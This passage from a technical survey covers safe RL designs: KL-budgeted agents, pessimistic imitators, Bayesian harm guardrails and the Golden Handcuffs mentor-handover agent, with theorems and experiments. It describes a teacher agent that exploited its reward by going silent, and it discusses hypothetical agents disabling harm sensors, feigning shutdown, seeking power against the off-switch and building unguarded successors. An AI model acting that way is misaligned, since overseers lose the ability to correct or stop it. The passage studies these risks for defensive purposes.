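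Now suppose silence earns the most reward, so the agent never answers from step one million on. The first silence uses 6.6 bits of the agent's 20-bit budget, because the imitator gave it a probability of 1 per cent. But each silence makes the second model a hundred times more likely relative to the first. The second silence uses 6.6 bits, the third 5.7 and the fourth 1.0, and all later ones together use less than 0.02, so the agent can stay silent forever. Measured against the real mentor instead of the imitator, a thousand silences would use about 6,640 bits.

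Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $U$ be the utility function the agent maximizes, such as its total reward, and let $E$ be an event that has just happened for the first time. Let $\xi$ be the Bayesian mixture that predicts both the mentor's actions and the observations, and let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program for $x$. For any target $v$ below the best value that is possible according to $\xi$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is worth more than $v$ and satisfies

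$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le \Delta,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d \ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $\xi(h)$ is the probability the mixture assigned to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant that covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

In the proof, every mentor-model has a variant that copies it until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy worth more than $v$ and follows it. The variant's program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer. Until $E$ happens, the two make the same predictions, so the variant keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Together, the variants hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of all the weight, and they all predict the same reward-maximizing policy. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that this policy gives it, which limits the divergence to $\Delta$ bits.

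The proof of the 2020 precedent theorem also relies on a model that the evidence cannot yet rule out. That model makes the agent cautious, whereas such models here keep the penalty for reckless behaviour low.

Rounding the target can keep the term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ small, even though a long history has a tiny probability that may take many digits to write down. If $v\,\xi(h)$ is around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, about 40 bits are enough to specify it to within 2 per cent.

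The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data makes simple unprecedented events harder to find, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can be as trivial as the clock reaching step one trillion. A patient agent can imitate the base policy until then without using any of its budget, and use all of it afterwards.

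The theorem gives an upper limit on the budget a near-optimal policy needs, so it doesn't show that any particular budget is safe. The result is worrying only if near-maximal reward is dangerous, as it would be for an agent able to seize control of its reward. Code for planning may take hundreds of bits, and the theorem would then not apply to a budget of 20 bits. The help-desk agent needs only 20 bits because staying silent takes no planning.

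### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, which they considered nearly state of the art in 2024, served as the base policy and wrote the student's lines. A second model, DistilBERT, scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

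At first they used the standard method, a constant penalty per token, but couldn't find a workable setting. Once the agent discovered a strategy with enough reward, the penalty no longer mattered, and a penalty heavy enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a network with a fixed budget for each conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

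With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of the budget in the first few turns, after which staying silent used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for all of this, but the agent still used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

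A budget of 10 nats is enough to let an agent always do something that the base policy does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers would respond with repeated silence even that often, especially to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent's behavior differed more from that of human teachers than from that of the model that imitates them.

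They then doubled the length of the conversations but kept the same total divergence budget, which halved the divergence per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with the 10-nat budget and became more frequent with the 20-nat budget. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the base model's teacher to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7 per cent of cases and to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 per cent.

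Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment tests only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour for reasons other than maximizing reward, so the result doesn't confirm that reward-maximizing policies have short descriptions. They also consider both the base model and the training too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned accurately from poor examples, without excessive Bayesian open-mindedness. Text from the internet includes badly formatted transcripts, and after several blank turns, another blank turn may be a correct prediction. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations, but in both cases the budget failed to keep the teacher's behaviour normal.

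### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

The proposed repair uses the pessimistic imitator of 2021 as the base policy. With a low enough threshold $\alpha$, the imitator probably never gives an action more probability than the mentor would. Lower base probabilities mean higher divergence, so if an agent's divergence from the imitator is within a given limit, its divergence from the mentor is too.

In the help-desk example, suppose both mentor-models are in the plausible set. The lowest probability of silence is 0.01 at every step, so each silence uses 6.6 bits and a budget of 20 bits allows only three. The lowest probability of an answer is 0, because the second model predicts no more answers, so the agent can't answer on its own and asks the mentor. Once the mentor answers a question, that refutes the second model and the agent can answer again.

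The agent must therefore be allowed not to choose an action. The designers can assign a utility of 0 to any history that ends this way, so that the agent acts whenever its budget permits, and a mentor can step in when it doesn't. Using a pessimistic imitator instead of an ordinary Bayesian one makes the agent avoid anything the mentor might never do, rather than only what it knows the mentor would never do.

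A large budget can be unsafe even with a perfect base policy. If the mentor would cause some disaster with a probability of one in a trillion, an agent with a budget of 20 bits could raise that probability to about 53 per cent, and an agent with 1 bit could still raise it to 3 per cent. Only actions to which the base policy gives a probability of exactly 0 are impossible under every finite budget, and a realistic model of a human may give few actions that probability.

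Cohen and colleagues could not test the repair because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. An ensemble of several trained models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important hypothesis. They also cite the 2021 result that the imitator's requests become rare, but they don't prove that this holds for an agent that maximizes reward, which may seek out different situations from one that only imitates.

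*Learning When to Stop* (2026) develops a related imitation learner that can abstain. The learner's guarantees extend to experts whose policy is not in its class, whom the 2021 theorem does not cover.

Readers of a forum post about the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, disagreed about how useful such an agent would be. One objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria and reward it, even if the steps towards it look unlike anything they would have done. Another reader replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first objection seems stronger for long projects, in which a small budget has to cover every unusual step. Cohen and colleagues expect only "decently-superhuman performance" from their approach.

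### An upper limit on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies worst-case reasoning to a separate safety check, called a guardrail. Another system proposes an action, and the guardrail rejects it if the risk of harm might be too high. The guardrail has no mentor to take over. Its designers need a source of data about harm, but they don't have to write down a definition of it. The paper leaves open how to build such a source.

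Each world-model gives its own probability that the action will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the models to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote can overrule that expert, so the committee can instead act on the most alarming forecast, as long as it ignores members whose theories fit the evidence badly.

The simpler of the two results assumes that the observations are independent samples from one fixed distribution. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior weight by its harm probability and picks the model with the highest product. After enough data, that model's harm probability is at least as high as the true one, because the true model eventually has the most weight and another model can have a higher product only if it predicts more harm. For example, if the true model has weight 0.6 and predicts harm with probability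 0.05, its product is 0.03. A rival with weight 0.1 and a harm probability of 0.4 has a product of 0.04, so the guardrail uses 0.4.

The guarantee does not specify how much data is enough. Early on, a false model might have weight 0.9 and a harm probability of 0.01, while the true one has weight 0.02 and a harm probability of 0.4. The false model has the larger product of weight and harm probability (0.009 against 0.008), so the guardrail would estimate a 1 per cent risk when the real risk is 40 per cent.

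An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent. For this general case, Bengio and colleagues use the same kind of plausible set as the 2021 imitator, now made up of world-models. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\mu)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$P_\mu(\text{harm}\mid h_{<t},a)\;\le\;\max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\alpha}_t}P_\nu(\text{harm}\mid h_{<t},a)$$

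at every step and for every proposed action. This holds from the start, without any waiting period, because the true environment probably never leaves the set.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and give harm probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. Their weighted average is 0.058, so a guardrail that uses the average and tolerates a 10 per cent risk would allow the action. With $\alpha=0.04$, the set includes the third model, so the worst-case estimate is 0.9 and a guardrail that uses it rejects the action. With $\alpha=0.1$, the set excludes the third model and the worst-case estimate falls to 0.02, which is lower than the average.

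An agent can tamper with the record of harm, just as it can with reward. While the sensors work, a model of actual harm fits the data as well as a model of recorded harm, so with a small enough $\alpha$ both probably stay in the set. If disabling the sensors counts as harm under the first model, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But once the sensors have failed, their false records count as evidence against that model.

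### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit, a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average payoffs. There were ten options, and a hidden string of ten bits determined how well each one paid. To make high reward dangerous, the bandit exploded and ended the game if any single payoff exceeded a set level. The agent favoured options that it expected to pay well. It could make up to 25 choices in each of the 10,000 games.

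The worst-case guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed similarly to a guardrail that averaged over the models, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as cautious as the worst-case rule with a low $\alpha$.

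A guardrail that allowed a 10 per cent risk per choice often failed to save the agent, even with access to the hidden string. If every choice carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices would be 93 per cent. A limit on the risk of each choice doesn't limit the total risk unless it accounts for the number of choices.

The guarantee was also hard to use. There are 1,024 possible strings, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and very low values made the guardrail reject nearly everything. With a large $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of options that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

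These results give little reason to prefer the worst case to the average, but the game favoured averaging. The hidden string came from exactly the distribution the agent used as its prior, so the averaged probabilities were as accurate as they could be. A worst-case rule should help more when the prior is poor, which the experiment didn't test.

### Who provides the oracle?

Both results assume a Bayesian oracle that can calculate the posterior and the probability of harm. In a forum post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of the paper's co-authors agreed that obtaining such an oracle is the hard part. It may require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The co-author described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

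The post also reproduces Bengio's argument that more computing power could make this approach safer, because trained estimators would come closer to the true posterior. But the system that proposes the actions may also benefit from it, and Bengio lists two open questions. One is how to stop that system from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate. The other is how to keep the guardrail from being far too cautious, for which the 2024 paper suggests adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

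*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the guardrail part of a proposal by Bengio and others for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a set limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that such a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful system. The paper adds that if the filter is as capable as the system it guards, it is unclear why anyone would still need the untrusted system.

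*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a later guardrail that withholds a prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount compared with withholding it. According to the paper, situations where abstaining is itself dangerous need a separate analysis, and an agent would need a cautious default action for when its own proposal looks riskier.

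## An agent made cautious by a large imagined loss (2026)

The Golden Handcuffs agent, which Ebtekar and Cohen introduced in 2026, hands control to a mentor when it judges the risk too high. Unlike a guardrail, which can only block an action, the mentor can carry on with the task. When the mentor isn't in control, the agent pursues reward much as AIXI does, without a plausible set or a minimum over world-models. Its caution comes from its prior, which allows for a loss far worse than any it will actually suffer. The name refers to pay so generous that an employee can't afford to leave the job.

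### A loss that never has to happen

The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the designers let the agent's world-models predict rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number they choose. The agent then maximizes expected discounted reward as usual. The loss only has to be possible as far as the agent knows, even if nobody could impose it.

Suppose the agent has earned good rewards for a long time, so that its familiar behaviour is worth 0.9. A novel action would lead either to a value of 1 or, with probability $p$, to a reward of $-1{,}000$ forever. The agent has 0.1 to gain and about 1,000 to lose, so it takes the action only if $p$ is below about one in 10,000. If the worst possible reward were 0, it would take the action at any $p$ below 10 per cent.

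Good rewards strengthen this effect. If familiar behaviour were worth only 0.1, the agent would have more to gain and would accept a risk of about one in 1,100. Good rewards are also evidence against world-models in which familiar behaviour leads to $-L$, but not against a model in which only the novel action leads to the loss, since that model predicted the same rewards.

Shifting and rescaling all rewards doesn't change which policy is best if the rewards never stop. With $L = 999$, the agent therefore plans like an ordinary Bayesian maximizer with rewards between 0 and 1 whose operators never give it a reward below 0.999. Almost the whole reward scale is below any reward it has received.

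The imagined loss is not enough by itself to keep the agent cautious if every action seems to carry a considerable risk of $-L$. Suppose a familiar action worth 0.9 carries a 1 per cent risk of $-1{,}000$ forever, and an untested action carries a 0.9 per cent risk of the same loss and otherwise earns nothing. The agent would choose the untested action. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore add an override for when even the best option looks bad.

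### Rollouts, the safety trigger and the optimal action

The agent has several mentors and a fixed probability of selecting each. When a mentor is not already in charge, a step goes as follows:

1. With probability $\eta(t) = t^{-1/3}$, the agent starts a rollout. It selects a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for $H(t) = \ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps.
2. If no rollout starts, it computes $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})$, the highest expected value that any policy has under its mixture of world-models $\xi$. If this is $-1$ or less, a mentor chooses the action for this one step.
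3. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that maximizes expected value under $\xi$.

True values are never negative, so a predicted value of $-1$ can't be an accurate forecast. It indicates the agent still gives noticeable weight to models that include an enormous loss. With $L = 1{,}000$, a probability of 0.2 per cent that the loss starts now and lasts forever is enough to set off the trigger, however good the other possibilities are.

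The rollouts let the agent see what its mentors can achieve. Without them, an agent that handed over control only when it expected disaster might never see this and settle into a mediocre routine. Rollouts become less frequent over time, but they also become longer, which lets the agent see rewards that arrive long after the mentor's first action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a rollout at step 1,000 starts with probability 0.1 and lasts about 115 steps. At step one billion, the probability is 0.001 and the length is about 345 steps.

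The agent ignores the mentors when it plans. It computes the best policy as if it would remain in control forever, although rollouts and the trigger will sometimes interrupt it.

### Keeping up with the best mentor

The capability theorem assumes that the true environment is in the class and that its rewards are never negative. It compares the agent with every mentor whose selection probability is at least some $\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which the agent's true value at step $t$ falls short of the best of these mentors, or 0 if it doesn't fall short. Let $D = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. Then, for any number of steps $T$,

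$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^2\right] \le\;& \tfrac{1}{4}D\,T^{2/3}\ln T + 12\,T^{1/3}D^2(L+1)^2 + 8D^3L(L+1)^2\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} \\ &+ 4\,T^{2/3}\left(\frac{L+2}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} + 6\,T^{2/3}(L+1)^2.\end{aligned}$$

The first term covers the time spent in rollouts, when a poor mentor may be in charge. The second and third cover plans that later rollouts or the safety trigger might interrupt. The fourth, usually the most important, covers the agent's mistakes about what its mentors would achieve. The last covers rewards after the end of a rollout.

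Every term grows more slowly than $T$, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The benchmark is also stricter than any single mentor, because it uses whichever mentor is best at each step. If one mentor cooks well and another cleans well, and each task lasts much longer than the agent looks ahead, the agent has to keep up with the first while cooking and with the second while cleaning.

As in the 2020 design, this guarantee does not account for damage already done, so protection against traps has to come from the safety theorem.

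### Where the exponent comes from

The exponent of 2/3 is a compromise between learning from the mentors and doing the task. A Bayesian mixture that gave the truth a prior weight of $w(\mu)$ can't keep making large errors about what actually happens. The proof uses the standard result that the expected sum of the squared errors in probability over the agent's whole life is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$.

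This limit applies to predictions about the agent's actual behaviour, rollouts included. A given mentor starts a rollout with a probability of at least $\varepsilon\,\eta(t)$. If the agent is wrong by $d$ about the results of that rollout, its overall predictions are therefore wrong by at least $\varepsilon\,\eta(t)\,d$. Dividing by this small probability and squaring turns the limit of $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ into

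$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\eta(T)^2}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} = \frac{T^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

More frequent rollouts would reduce these errors but give more of the agent's time to mentors. If the probability of starting a rollout fell like $t^{-a}$, the loss from rollouts would be on the order of $T^{1-a}$, ignoring logarithms, and the loss from errors on the order of $T^{2a}$. With $a = 0.1$, the loss from rollouts would be $T^{0.9}$. With $a = 0.5$, the loss from errors would be $T$, and the theorem would give no useful guarantee. The two losses are equal at $a = 1/3$, where both are $T^{2/3}$.

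Ebtekar and Cohen also count the steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its mentors. A step with a shortfall of at least $\varepsilon$ adds at least $\varepsilon^2$ to the sum of squares, so there can't be many of them. For every $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\#\{t\le T : \Delta_t \ge \varepsilon\}\right]}{T^{2/3+\varepsilon}} = 0,$$

where the comparison now includes every mentor with a selection probability of at least $\varepsilon/\log T$. Since that requirement gets weaker as $T$ grows, the comparison eventually includes any mentor the agent might select. Including rarely selected mentors multiplies the main term by $\log^2 T$, and the extra $\varepsilon$ in the exponent is there to absorb this factor.

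### Moments with a short description

The safety theorem measures how novel a moment is by its stopping complexity, an idea from Vovk and Pavlovic's *Universal probability-free prediction* (2016). They were trying to formalize Karl Popper's view that a scientific law must be open to refutation. They represent a law of nature by the set of finite records that would refute it. No record in the set may be a continuation of another, so a history can refute each law only once. They point out that such a law corresponds to a stopping time in probability theory, which is a rule for when to stop that uses only what has happened so far.

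Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017) explain the idea in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* with directions for a driver. To tell her to take the $N$th exit, you need about $\log N$ bits, or about 20 for the millionth. To tell her to take the first exit after the first bridge, you need the same few words however far away the bridge is. She can't follow an instruction to take the last exit before the bridge, because she has to turn off before she knows which exit that is.

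The stopping complexity $K_{\text{stop}}(h)$ of an agent's history $h$ is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at the present, without seeing what comes next. If a red light has just come on for the first time, a short program can halt there, whether at step 50 or step five billion. An ordinary step in a long routine may have no shorter description than its number, which for step 748,213 takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends.

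The measure also counts some moments as novel when nothing has happened. For example, step $2^{40}$ has a much shorter description than most of its neighbours, and early moments all have low stopping complexity because their step numbers are small. But no history can be full of novel moments, since each program halts at most once along it. In the version that Andreev and colleagues study, fewer than $2^n$ moments of any history have a complexity below $n$ bits.

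Ebtekar and Cohen's proof uses a closely related quantity, the stopping probability:

$$M_{\text{stop}}(h) = \sum_{p\,:\,p\text{ halts exactly at the end of }h} 2^{-|p|}$$

The stopping probability is the chance that a program made of random bits would halt at the present moment. If even one 12-bit program halts at that moment, the probability is at least $2^{-12}$, so a low stopping complexity always means a high stopping probability.

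### How a program that halts now brings in the mentor

The safety theorem states that there is a constant $c$, which depends only on the reference computer, with two properties:

- If $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}) \ge c/(L+1)$, the predicted value is $-1$ or less, so a mentor acts.
- If the optimizing policy does act, it chooses an action $a_t$ for which $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}a_t) < c/(L+1)$.

The proof constructs world-models in which an endless loss begins at the present moment. Take any program $p'$ that has reproduced everything the agent has observed so far, and any program $q$ that halts exactly now. A combined program runs $p'$ to generate the observations and rewards and feeds the resulting history to $q$. As long as $q$ keeps reading more of the history, the combined program passes on the output of $p'$. Once $q$ halts, the combined program outputs a reward of $-L$ at every step.

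The instruction for combining two programs has some fixed length of $k$ bits. The agent's universal prior amounts to running a program made of random bits. Such a program starts with the instruction with probability $2^{-k}$, and the bits that follow supply $p'$ and $q$ independently. Adding up all the suitable pairs gives

$$P_\xi(\text{endless loss from now on}\mid h_{<t}) \ge 2^{-k}M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}).$$

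If the loss begins, the agent's value is $-L$, and otherwise it is at most 1. Therefore

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \le 1-(L+1)\,2^{-k}M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}),$$

which is $-1$ or less whenever $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}) \ge 2^{k+1}/(L+1)$. This proves the first property, with $c = 2^{k+1}$.

Suppose the combining instruction takes 10 bits and a 12-bit program halts at the present. The agent must then assign a probability of at least $2^{-22}$, about one in four million, to an endless loss that starts now. If $L+1$ is $2^{23}$, about 8.4 million, the expected loss outweighs anything the agent could gain, and the trigger fires.

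The same calculation applies to the history followed by a proposed action. If a short program halts right after that action, the action is worth $-1$ or less. The optimizing policy acts only when its best action is worth more than $-1$, so it never chooses such an action.

The 2020 precedent theorem relies on a similar copy of only the true environment, and that copy can lose its influence by chance. In the Golden Handcuffs proof, every world-model that fits the history has its own copy with an endless loss, so the copies always have the required share of the agent's belief. The safety theorem therefore holds with certainty and doesn't depend on $w(\mu)$. The true environment doesn't need to be in the class, because the universal prior gives some probability to every finite history.

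### How large the loss must be

To apply the theorem to a particular danger, let $E$ be an event that some program can recognise from the history, and let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that does so. A slightly longer program can halt when $E$ happens for the $n$th time. It only has to count, which adds the length of a description of $n$ and a fixed number of bits. At that moment, up to a constant,

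$$K_{\text{stop}} \le K(E) + \log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2(n+1).$$

With the safety theorem, this implies that the optimizing policy can cause the $n$th occurrence of $E$ only if

$$n\log_2^2(n+1) > L\cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the event. For the first occurrence, the left side is 1. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the optimizing policy is never the first to cause $E$. Either a mentor causes it, or it doesn't happen through an action at all.

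A larger $L$ also extends the protection to repetitions. If $L$ is 1,024 times the minimum, the agent leaves the first 37 occurrences to its mentors. Once the mentor has set a precedent, the 2020 theorem gives this protection only if each repetition is treated as a separate event.

The event can be one the agent didn't cause. If an alarm sounds for the first time, a short program can halt at that moment, so a mentor takes the next step if $L$ is large enough. The next few steps also have short descriptions, such as "the third step after the first alarm", so with a somewhat larger $L$ the mentor keeps control for a while. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the mentor could use this time to take any precaution, including shutting the agent down.

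One value of $L$ covers every sufficiently simple event, so the designers don't have to list the events, but they must guess how long a description of the worst dangers would be. For a delayed harm such as the poisoned lake, the program must also contain a way to predict the outcome, and those bits count towards $K(E)$.

### The price of a large L

The capability theorem shows what a large $L$ might cost. Suppose that $K(E)+C$ is 30 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text and has to cover the constant as well. Then $L$ must be $2^{30}$, about a billion. Suppose also that $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-100}$ and that there is a single mentor, so that $\varepsilon = 1$. The fourth term of the bound becomes

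$$4(L+2)^2\,T^{2/3}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)} \approx 3.2\times10^{20}\;T^{2/3}.$$

A shortfall can't exceed 1, so the sum of $T$ squared shortfalls can't exceed $T$, whatever the agent does. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only when it is below $T$. This term alone doesn't fall below $T$ until $T$ reaches about $3\times10^{61}$. An agent that had made a billion decisions a second since the Big Bang would have made about $4\times10^{26}$.

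Every additional bit in $K(E)+C$ doubles $L$ and multiplies this waiting time by 64. Using ten mentors with equal selection probabilities multiplies it by a million, because each mentor gets only a tenth of the rollouts. The prior weight of the truth matters much less. Even if long training raised that weight from $2^{-100}$ to 0.5, the term would not fall below $T$ before about $3\times10^{55}$ steps.

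These numbers are a loose upper bound, and they don't forecast how long a real agent would take. The factor $(L+2)^2$ appears because the proof allows for every error in the agent's predictions being about the enormous loss. It counts uncertainty about whether it will rain tomorrow as if it were uncertainty about losing a billion. Most errors would make far less difference, so the agent could catch up with its mentors much earlier, but the theorem doesn't show when.

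Some of the delay is real, however. Early step numbers have short descriptions, so a large $L$ makes the agent defer to a mentor on many early steps. Raising $L$ also makes the agent more cautious about harmless novelties. Ebtekar and Cohen write that only experiments can show whether some setting of $L$ is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

### Compared with the 2020 agent

The two designs aim at the same goal and differ in nearly every part:

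| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Maximizes the lowest value in a plausible set of models | Maximizes the average value over all models, with possible rewards down to $-L$ |
| Reason to ask | The mentor's sampled value exceeds the pessimistic value plus noise, or the pessimistic value is 0 | The predicted value is $-1$ or less, or a random rollout starts |
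| Mentors | One | Several |
| Performance | Reaches the mentor's level in the limit, with no rate | Shortfalls of $\varepsilon$ or more on fewer than about $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$ steps |
| Safety | Probability of at least $1-(1-\beta)/(c_E\,w(\mu))$ for each event | Certain for all events with $K(E)+C \le \log_2 L$ |
| Effect of $w(\mu)$ | $1/w(\mu)$ in the safety bound | None on safety, $\ln(1/w(\mu))$ in the performance bound |

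Averaging makes the new agent's plans more consistent. As a Bayesian maximizer, it carries out its plan unless a mentor interrupts, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent may abandon a plan when its worst plausible model changes. The new agent also needs no hypotheses about its mentors' policies, since it observes the results of the rollouts.

The more complex the event $E$ is, the closer the 2020 agent's $\beta$ must be to 1 and the larger the newer agent's $L$ must be. Each extra bit needed to describe $E$ roughly halves the constant $c_E$, so $L$ has to double. The 2020 agent's $\beta$ must also be closer to 1 when the agent is more uncertain about the world. With $c_E = 2^{-30}$ and $w(\mu) = 2^{-100}$, limiting the chance of failure to 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be about $7\times10^{-42}$. The newer agent needs an $L of around a billion, which leaves no chance of failure. The newer theorem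 also sets no limit on how long a program may take to recognise the event, although an agent with such a broad prior is incomputable.

The old query rule has one advantage, which is that the agent queries the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better. Rollouts start at random, whether or not the agent has anything left to learn, so a mentor might have to take over halfway through a delicate task that the agent was doing well.

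### Results the mentors can't reach

The safety theorem covers welcome events as well as harmful ones, so it can keep the agent from surpassing its mentors. Suppose $E$ is a chess victory over an opponent that no mentor can beat. If $E$ has a short enough description, the optimizing policy won't make the winning move. The trigger may pass that move to a mentor, who could find it if the position is easy by then. But Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent is limited to what its mentors can do when an achievement needs superhuman skill through the last step.

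They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, provided formal verification can show them to be safe. This moves part of the problem to the mentors, because a verified mentor with superhuman abilities would already be much of what the designers hoped to build.

A larger $L$ makes the limit stricter. With $K(E)+C$ at 30 bits, the theorem rules out only events that are extremely easy to describe, and a chess victory probably isn't one of them. The agent could then achieve many things for the first time, but the theorem wouldn't rule out a complicated catastrophe. If the designers raise $L$ until the theorem covers the catastrophe, they also rule out first-time successes of the same complexity.

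### Mentors who take over from each other

The safety guarantee is only useful if the mentors don't cause $E$ themselves. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that this is harder to ensure when each mentor inherits the past actions of the others and of the agent. For example, one mentor might always drive on the left and another always on the right. Each is safe on a road where all the other cars drive on the same side as it does. But if a rollout puts the second mentor in charge of a car that the first has driven into traffic, the second may cross into the oncoming lane and cause a crash. This would be consistent with the theorem, because a mentor caused the crash.

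A single mentor can also inherit a dangerous situation from the agent, as in the 2020 design. Having several mentors adds ways for this to happen. The designers can't rule these out by testing each mentor alone, because they would have to know how each behaves in situations that only the others would create. A mentor that first looks for signs of trouble and then makes cautious corrections would be more suitable than one that is only good at its own routine.

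### A successor without the handcuffs

The most serious problem Ebtekar and Cohen describe is that the agent might build another agent that lacks the safeguard. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the new one.

The paper compares its design with an older idea for making an agent accept being switched off. In the older design, the agent can act only while a shutdown signal is off, and it plans as if the signal will always stay off. It therefore has no reason to guard the shutdown button, since it plans as if the button does nothing. But it might learn that people expect the button to work and will scrap the agent if it keeps running after they press it. It could then pretend to be switched off. Pretending reduces its reward, so it might also try to persuade people not to press the button, or seek enough power that pressing it no longer matters.

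The Golden Handcuffs agent also plans as if nobody will ever take over from it. Ebtekar and Cohen expect it to be more robust because its own predictions trigger the override, so the mentor can step in when something unexpected goes wrong without anyone noticing the problem and pressing a button. This is a reasonable hope for failures that the agent registers as novel. The override offers less protection against a successor, which can keep acting after the original agent has handed over control.

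The safety theorem covers an event that no mentor has caused only if a program can recognise that event. No mentor has built a successor, but no program can recognise every successor, because no program can decide in general how another program will behave. An agent that writes software could start a successor that looks like an ordinary tool.

The designers could choose a broader event that is easy to check, such as starting any program whose text has not appeared before. This would cover successors built as new software, but also every useful new program. If the mentors normally write software, each new program they start would use up some of the protection. For the agent to leave even the thousandth new program to a mentor, $L$ would have to be about 100,000 times as large as for the first. Someone would still have to notice when one of the mentors' programs was a successor.

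## How quickly requests to the mentor become rare

Each of the agents that can hand control to a mentor does so less and less often, but the guarantees differ in strength. To compare them, let $N$ be a number of steps, or of episodes for the boxed agent, and let $p_i$ be the probability of a query at step or episode $i$. The expected number of queries in the first $N$ steps or episodes is the expected sum of these probabilities. If this number grows more slowly than $N$, the expected fraction of steps or episodes with a query goes to zero.

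This number grows at most like $\sqrt N$ for the boxed agent and at most like $N^{2/3}$ for the imitator. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, it is about $N^{2/3}\ln N$. For the pessimistic agent, it also grows more slowly than $N$, but nobody has shown how much more slowly.

### The boxed agent has only so much to learn

BoMAI queries in proportion to the information it expects to gain from an episode under the mentor. In the journal version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues prove an explicit limit on the squares of its query probabilities:

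$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}p_i^2\;\le\; C,\qquad C=\frac{\kappa\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)\,w(\pi^m)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior over pairs of a world-model and a mentor-model, and $w(\pi^m)$ is the prior weight of the mentor's true policy.

The query probability $p_i$ is squared because it enters the calculation twice. By the query rule, the agent expects to gain at least $p_i/\kappa$ in information if the mentor acts. The mentor acts with probability $p_i$, so the agent's overall expected gain from the episode is at least $p_i^2/\kappa$.

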